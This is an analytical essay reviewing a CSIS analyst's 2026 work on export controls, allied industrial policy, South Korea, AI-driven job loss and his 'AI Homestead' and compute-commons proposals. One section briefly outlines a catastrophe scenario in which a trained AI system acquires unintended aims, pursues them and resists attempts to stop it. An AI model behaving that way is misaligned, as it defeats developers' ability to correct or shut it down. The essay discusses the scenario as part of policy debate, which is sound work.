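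The third strategy is to defend innovators and their networks. Washington would restrict imports from firms that sell below cost, that force others to license technology, or that buy up rivals to close them, rather than ban or tax a whole category of Chinese goods. Each restriction would have an expiry date. This is more precise than the 2025 tariffs, but officials would have to prove a Chinese firm's real costs, which cheap land and state loans hide.

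Girishankar and his co-authors want narrower and faster export controls under a new group of allied governments, similar to CoCom. The current group, the Wassenaar Arrangement, doesn't target China or make its members' licensing decisions consistent. CoCom's members sometimes broke its rules, and a new group could have the same problem.

One of their surprising export proposals is to keep tight limits on AI chips but actively encourage Chinese firms to train models on American cloud services, where providers could check who the customers are and cut off military users. Yet they complain in the same report that American cloud providers trained the models behind the Chinese military's surveillance systems. Identity checks might catch an army laboratory that rents computers openly, but they would do little to stop a private company from training a model and selling it to the army a year later.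 In November 2026, the Commerce Department instead restricted China's remote access to advanced compute.

### Who would pay?

The authors name the contributors to the Technology Dexterity Fund but don't say how much each would contribute. They expect much of the allied money to come from investments that South Korea, Japan and Britain promised in trade deals, and from agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

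The difficulty is that somebody has to cover the hypothetical refinery's shortfall of $5 million a year. Private investors in the fund would expect a return, so they won't cover it unless they value secure supplies for their own sake. American taxpayers could cover it through a guaranteed price. The Defense Department already guarantees a price for MP Materials, an American rare-earth company. It also invested $400 million in the company and promised to buy its entire output. Import restrictions would pass the cost to American manufacturers through higher prices. Otherwise the cost would fall on allied governments, whose voters may ask why they are subsidizing a refinery in another country.

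Whether the plan eases Girishankar's trilemma depends on where the plants are built. In January 2026 the fund's purpose was joint investment in "U.S. technology capabilities", which would leave allies paying for American factories. The proposed trade agreements offer allies more. A partner would earn lower tariffs by meeting targets, such as buying fewer Chinese inputs, and members could count one another's parts as their own under the rules of origin. Biden's agreements didn't offer such market access. But one of the targets is to invest in the United States, so part of the old conflict remains.

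### Economic warriors

Girishankar thinks Washington also lacks people who could carry out such a plan. In *America Needs Economic Warriors*, he wrote that the United States had "improvised piecemeal policies and hoped for the best", while China combined strategy, coordination and trained staff. He wants people who can connect trade, technology and finance, and who, before a policy starts, use economic war games to test how a rival might respond. CSIS quotes him as calling this "economic warrior class" a national priority for government, business, universities, think tanks and philanthropies.

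*Tech Edge* proposes a central office for economic security and technology where these people could work. The office could direct government departments, move money between priorities and report to the president.

Others have reached similar conclusions. One essay in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defense and foreign policy, calls for an economic security workforce and a new academic discipline to train it. Another essay in the magazine also recommends investing in people, but only after establishing a common definition of economic statecraft so that agencies can plan together. That order seems sensible, because a university can't design a course until it knows what graduates should be able to do.

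The government is short of staff, especially at the Commerce bureau that enforces export controls, but this explains only some of the failures Girishankar describes. China cut off rare earth exports to Japan in 2010, so Washington had 15 years' warning before the restrictions of 2025. Analysts knew about the danger, but successive administrations did too little about it. Better war games help only if a president listens to the people who run them, and a president who wants tariffs for several conflicting reasons may not listen.

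### What he asks of South Korea

In his July 2026 report on South Korea, Girishankar applies these ideas to an ally. He argues that exports alone won't keep the country prosperous. Its trade surplus with China, including Hong Kong, fell from $99.7 billion in 2018 to $19.6 billion in 2025 as Chinese firms displaced Korean electronics, batteries and other goods. He estimates that South Korea lost $158.9 billion in exports to mainland China over seven years, measured against the 2018 level. Memory chip sales boomed in 2018, so the comparison probably overstates the loss.

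He wants South Korea to become an "ecosystem power", a country whose firms make the parts that everyone else has to design around. He compares the smartphone industry to Lego, in which thousands of firms make bricks but only a few decide how the bricks connect. Samsung makes phones, screens and chips, yet it relies on Google's Android software and Arm's chip architecture. His best Korean example is the high-bandwidth memory that SK Hynix makes for AI chips, because Nvidia would have to redesign its products to do without it. Nvidia's need for that kind of memory doesn't show that it needs SK Hynix, though. *Tech Edge* puts the company's share of the market at just over half, and rivals supply the rest.

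He thinks South Korea should tie its companies into American AI infrastructure, defense production and mineral processing, and protect its chip factories from Chinese hackers. It should also make its regulation more predictable and help more mid-sized firms grow. South Korea's public investment funds, including the national pension fund, manage about $1.5 trillion, and he wants them to help finance strategic projects, for instance through arrangements in which one investor takes the first losses. He says this shouldn't politicize pensions, but that will be hard to avoid if the pension fund takes the first losses.

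In return, Washington should give South Korea lasting access to American AI, defense and energy markets, and "stop treating South Korea as a tariff problem". He points out that allies temporarily lost access to Anthropic's most capable models in 2026. Korean officials could see that as a reason to build their own. Seoul has already chosen five groups of companies to develop a fully domestic AI system. Asia Business Daily's *CSIS on South Korea's AI Strategy* summarized the *Tech Edge* view that AI has so many interdependent layers that one country will struggle to develop it alone.

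Girishankar's advice against hedging between the United States and China is the least convincing part of the report. He argues that Chinese pressure is a deliberate strategy to make South Korea dependent, while American pressure comes from domestic politics and aims at a shared industrial base. Even if he is right about the motives, a Korean company deciding where to build a plant cares about what each government will do next, and he says that unpredictable rules discourage investment. Promises that survive a change of president would do more to discourage hedging than an argument about intentions. CNAS's *Invested Allies* (2026) takes the tension between the governments as given and looks to private companies to deepen cooperation in the meantime.

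## What does he say about AI's risks and who should gain from it?

Most of Girishankar's writing on AI concerns the race with China, but in 2026 he also wrote two short pieces for CSIS about what AI might do to Americans. They are a May commentary, *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?*, and the opening letter of a June newsletter, *Between Acceleration and P(Doom)*. In them, he proposes much more about jobs and wealth than about the safety of AI models.

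In the June letter, Girishankar describes a debate between people who want AI to advance without limits and people who fear for civilization. He thinks both sides wrongly treat AI as arriving everywhere at once, "like a flood", when it actually "percolates" through cracks in the economy. Top AI engineers and the construction workers who build data centers are in high demand, while paralegals, junior analysts and insurance adjusters face an uncertain future. He notes that employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had been remarkably stable, yet tech companies had laid off more than 115,000 people by the end of May.

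His description doesn't fit at least one well-known accelerationist, the investor Marc Andreessen, who came on his podcast that month and doesn't think AI is arriving like a flood. According to the summary of Andreessen and Girishankar's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), Andreessen argues that AI's largest effects are still ahead and that many of the biggest barriers are regulation, policy choices and infrastructure.

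### Does uneven spread answer the fear of losing control?

Arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe don't depend on it spreading evenly either. A typical argument for a high p(doom) starts with a lab that trains a system to be better than people at hacking, planning and persuasion. Training gives the system aims slightly different from the ones its developers intended, and they don't notice. The system then pursues those aims and resists attempts to stop it. A skeptic can doubt each step, but the argument requires only one system in one lab, whether or not insurers and law firms have adopted AI.

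The 2026 hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, is a much smaller example of the same problem. Lawfare, an online magazine on law and security, reports that it involved several OpenAI models, one of them still unreleased. The uneven spread of AI may even add to this kind of risk, because outsiders will find it hard to prepare for a system they have never seen. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Mind the Gaps* (2026) describes a widening gap between the most advanced models, which labs guard closely, and the ones the public can use.

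Girishankar's point works better against a slower kind of catastrophe, in which companies, courts and armies hand more and more decisions to AI until people can't take them back. That depends on wide adoption, and patchy adoption would give people time to notice trouble. But to set aside the fear of a single dangerous system, he would need to argue that people can control it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI is a tool people can keep control of without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Girishankar takes no position on this. He writes that "no one will get it entirely right" and asks for measures that help however fast AI moves.

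### Does he want rules for AI models?

Girishankar warns that the best models can already exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws unknown to the software's makers. He thinks "voluntary frameworks and light-touch executive action" have failed to settle how to govern such models. Under a voluntary framework, a company promises to test its models for dangerous abilities but faces no legal penalty if it doesn't. His colleagues Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams had made a similar complaint earlier that month about a new executive order on AI and cybersecurity.

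In June, Washington had imposed export controls that restricted who could get Anthropic's models, but they did not set rules for how the company tested them.

Although Girishankar says the voluntary approach has failed, neither piece proposes binding rules for AI models, such as licenses, mandatory tests, incident reports or legal liability. His "architecture" is a list of things to build: data centers, radio spectrum, clean electricity, an Energy Department program for scientific discovery with AI, better mathematical literacy, a larger cyber force, investment with allies and a cyber alliance with South Korea. The cyber force could help defend the country against an attack that used AI, but nothing on the list would stop a lab from releasing an unsafe model.

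It's also unclear whether he would bring back earlier rules. In the May commentary he mentions the Biden administration's "rigorous safety standards", but he criticizes slow industrial policy and subsidies overloaded with social and environmental conditions. Mehta is more direct about the labs. In *Out of Bounds*, written after the Hugging Face incident, Mehta (2026) found deep flaws in their security practices and in AI regulation, and set out how policymakers should respond.

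Some rules would meet Girishankar's own test that a policy should help however fast AI advances. For example, Congress could require independent experts to test a powerful model before its developer uses it internally. This would give someone outside the company a chance to catch any dangerous abilities, and if none ever appeared, the developer would lose a few weeks.

### How many jobs are at stake?

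Girishankar is more concerned with who gains from AI, a question he says now cuts across party lines. He worries most about the middle of the labor market. He cites a government count of about 20 million Americans in office, administrative and business jobs, and a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could already do 35 to 46 percent of their tasks. If the tasks are spread evenly, that is the work of 7 million to 9.2 million people. This isn't a forecast of job losses, and he says the pace of any losses is uncertain.

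Suppose ten insurance adjusters work 400 hours a week between them, and AI can do 40 percent of that work. That would free 160 hours, so the office could do without four adjusters. If checking the AI's work takes 40 of those hours, the office can spare only three. If faster service attracts enough new customers, the office still needs all ten.

By late 2026, the American labor market had weakened a little but hadn't lost jobs on anything like that scale. HRD America (2026), in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, reported 4.0 percent unemployment and stalled hiring. Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, and only 3 percent of 7 million in total. The count could be too high, because companies may blame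 AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or too low, because they seldom announce the jobs they leave unfilled. Goldman also estimates that construction work tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend, which supports Girishankar's point about demand for builders.

Unemployment figures can miss some of the harm he describes. He argues that the prolonged loss of an office job becomes "a balance-sheet problem", because families spend their savings, withdraw money from their retirement accounts and put off buying a home. A worker who takes $20,000 out of a retirement account at 40 gives up about $68,000 at 65, assuming a 5 percent annual return. People who quickly find worse jobs can lose wealth too. Revelio Labs (2026), in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, found that in middle-income countries half of the call center workers who moved on went into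 similar service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

### The AI Homestead

Girishankar says the Trump administration's reliance on deregulation risks leaving wealth and market power with a few large firms. As a remedy, he proposes the AI Homestead, a set of policies to give ordinary Americans skills, ownership and access to compute before the gains from AI become concentrated.

He first proposes that Congress offer vouchers and tax breaks for AI training, though the government wouldn't do the teaching. He expects the gap to widen between workers who know how to use AI and those who don't, and he also wants the country to keep up with China's efforts to spread AI through its economy. He gives no budget, but a $5,000 voucher for each of the 20 million office workers would cost $100 billion. It's also hard to know what to teach, since a course on checking an AI's insurance decisions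 is of little use if next year's model makes far fewer mistakes.

He wants states to recognize one another's occupational licenses so that workers can change jobs more easily. He says outdated licensing barriers constrain about a quarter of the workforce. That is close to the share of American workers who hold any license or certification, including surgeons, so it probably overstates the problem. Portable licenses would help an electrician who moves from Ohio to Virginia for data center work, but would do less for a customer support specialist, who doesn't need a license.

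He would add "AI transition insurance", unemployment insurance for people who lose their jobs directly because of automation. Proving the cause would be difficult. If an accounting firm buys AI software and dismisses five clerks, those clerks clearly qualify. But if a rival firm loses its customers to the automated one and closes, its clerks would have to show that AI was to blame. The simplest solution is to pay everyone who loses a job, whatever the cause, but that would just be more generous unemployment insurance.

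The business proposals are less likely to reach the people he worries about. He wants to extend the tax break for Qualified Small Business Stock to small businesses that use AI productively. The break lets investors in certain small corporations sell their shares after some years with little or no tax on the gain, but most small businesses are sole proprietorships or partnerships and have no stock to sell. He would also require federally supported ventures to give their workers shares if the venture has enough "AI content", though he doesn't say how much is enough. A paralegal who has lost her job at a law firm wouldn't get any shares. A worker who does get them could lose both her job and her savings if the company fails.

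Girishankar also wants Congress to treat personal data as an economic asset, so that people share in the value created from it. The payments could be small. If AI companies paid $10 billion a year for the data of about 340 million Americans, each person would get about $29. One person also has little bargaining power, because a company can train its model without her data. Groups could bargain for more, and Girishankar mentions communities as well as individuals.

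His most original proposal is the "compute commons". Hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centers, would have to give part of their computing capacity to local pools in return for major federal permits and support. Local entrepreneurs, schools and community colleges could use this capacity at below-market rates. He notes that opponents blocked or delayed $98 billion of data center projects in one quarter of 2025, so the companies have a reason to bargain. The proposal would cost Microsoft money, and Microsoft has ties to his own institution. CSIS's *The Golden Opportunity for American AI featuring Brad Smith* introduces Smith, Microsoft's president, as a CSIS trustee.

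He says five hyperscalers control 71 percent of the world's AI compute, up from 63 percent in early 2024. This is plausible given that *Tech Edge* estimates the United States had nearly three-quarters of it in early 2025, though the hyperscalers also own data centers abroad. But the 71 percent figure overstates their control over what people do with AI, because companies such as Microsoft and Amazon rent a lot of their capacity to other firms, including AI labs.

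He says data center growth in Virginia caused an 833 percent spike in capacity prices. The figure is accurate for most of the region served by PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of a dozen other states. PJM pays power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks, and its auction price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for 2024–25 to $269.92 for 2025–26. In most of Virginia the price was even higher, at about $444. Data centers were a major cause, but old power plants were also closing, and PJM had changed how it counts the capacity that plants can reliably supply. Capacity is only part of an electricity bill, so household bills rose far less. Girishankar puts the increase in Virginia at $11 a month.

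A compute commons would be cheap for the companies. Suppose a data center with 100,000 chips sets aside 1,000 of them and charges local users $1 an hour for each instead of $2. If those chips are always busy, the discount costs the company about $9 million a year. All 100,000 chips, at $40,000 each, would have cost it $4 billion. But the town may not have much use for 1,000 AI chips. A school is more likely to need a subscription to a finished AI product, and a startup can rent chips from anywhere, so many towns would do better with the $9 million.

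The condition would also fail to reach some data centers. A company that builds on private land may need mostly local and state permits, so the federal government would have less to bargain with.

### Is it like 1862?

Under the Homestead Act of 1862, a settler could claim up to 160 acres of public land for a small fee and own it after living on it and farming it for five years. The government eventually transferred 270 million acres this way. Girishankar treats the law as part of a larger package that included the Morrill Act of the same year, which used federal land to pay for colleges, and land grants that helped finance a railroad to the Pacific. His training vouchers correspond to the colleges, and his compute commons to the railroad, since he points out that the railroads carried mail at regulated rates in return for their land.

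The comparison with homesteading is weakest on ownership. A homesteader could sell the farm, borrow against it or leave it to her children. Girishankar says that towns with data centers should gain "an ownership stake", but he offers them cheaper access to computing. An hour of computing time is gone once somebody has used it, and the chips are out of date within several years. The government also controlled the land it gave away, whereas private companies own the chips.

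He acknowledges that the Homestead Act came at the expense of Native Americans, but this matters more to his argument than he allows. In the newsletter he praises Lincoln for asking "who would benefit" from westward expansion instead of trying to settle whether it was good or bad. For the people who already lived on the land, the main question was whether the expansion should happen. Lincoln also restricted how it happened. In June 1862, a month after he signed the Homestead Act, he signed a law banning slavery in the western territories. A government can spread the gains from something and also restrict how people do it, but Girishankar's plan for AI only spreads the gains.

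### Other ways to share the gains

Girishankar describes the AI Homestead as "not redistribution after the fact, but access before the frontier closes". The table uses invented amounts to compare his training vouchers with other proposals that would give people money or assets directly.

| Policy | Example | Cost | How soon it helps | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training vouchers | $5,000 for each of 20 million office workers | $100 billion, once | After training, if it leads to a better job | Workers with time to retrain |
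| Wage insurance | Half of a $15,000 pay cut for two years, for 1 million new people a year | $15 billion a year | With the first smaller paycheck | People who find worse-paid work |
| Cash transfers | $1,000 a year for 270 million adults | $270 billion a year | Within weeks | All adults, including those AI hasn't hurt |
| Universal basic capital | $5,000 in shares for each of 3.6 million newborns | $18 billion a year | In about 18 years | Children, not today's workers |

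Wage insurance best fits the worker he describes. It pays her part of the difference between her old wage and her new one, so she can take a lower-paid job quickly and perhaps keep her retirement savings. A former federal program did this for some workers over 50 who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. Wage insurance doesn't help people who can't find work. They would need his transition insurance or cash.

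Universal basic capital comes closest to his goal of turning wage earners into owners. If AI permanently moves income from workers to shareholders, retraining won't be enough, and people will need shares. But $5,000 invested at 5 percent yields only $250 a year, and giving all 340 million Americans $5,000 each at once would cost $1.7 trillion.

A good political argument for acting early, as Girishankar prefers, is that once a few companies and investors hold most of the gains, they can spend heavily to fight a new tax. But vouchers and tax breaks cost public money, so his plan still redistributes money, but earlier.

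The government could instead own part of the AI companies. Girishankar cites OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's call for a national wealth fund and taxes on robots. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (2026) discusses the government's growing portfolio of shares in private companies. A 5 percent stake in a company worth $1 trillion would be worth about $150 per American. It would also give the government a reason to regulate the company less strictly, since a strict safety rule could reduce the value of the government's shares.
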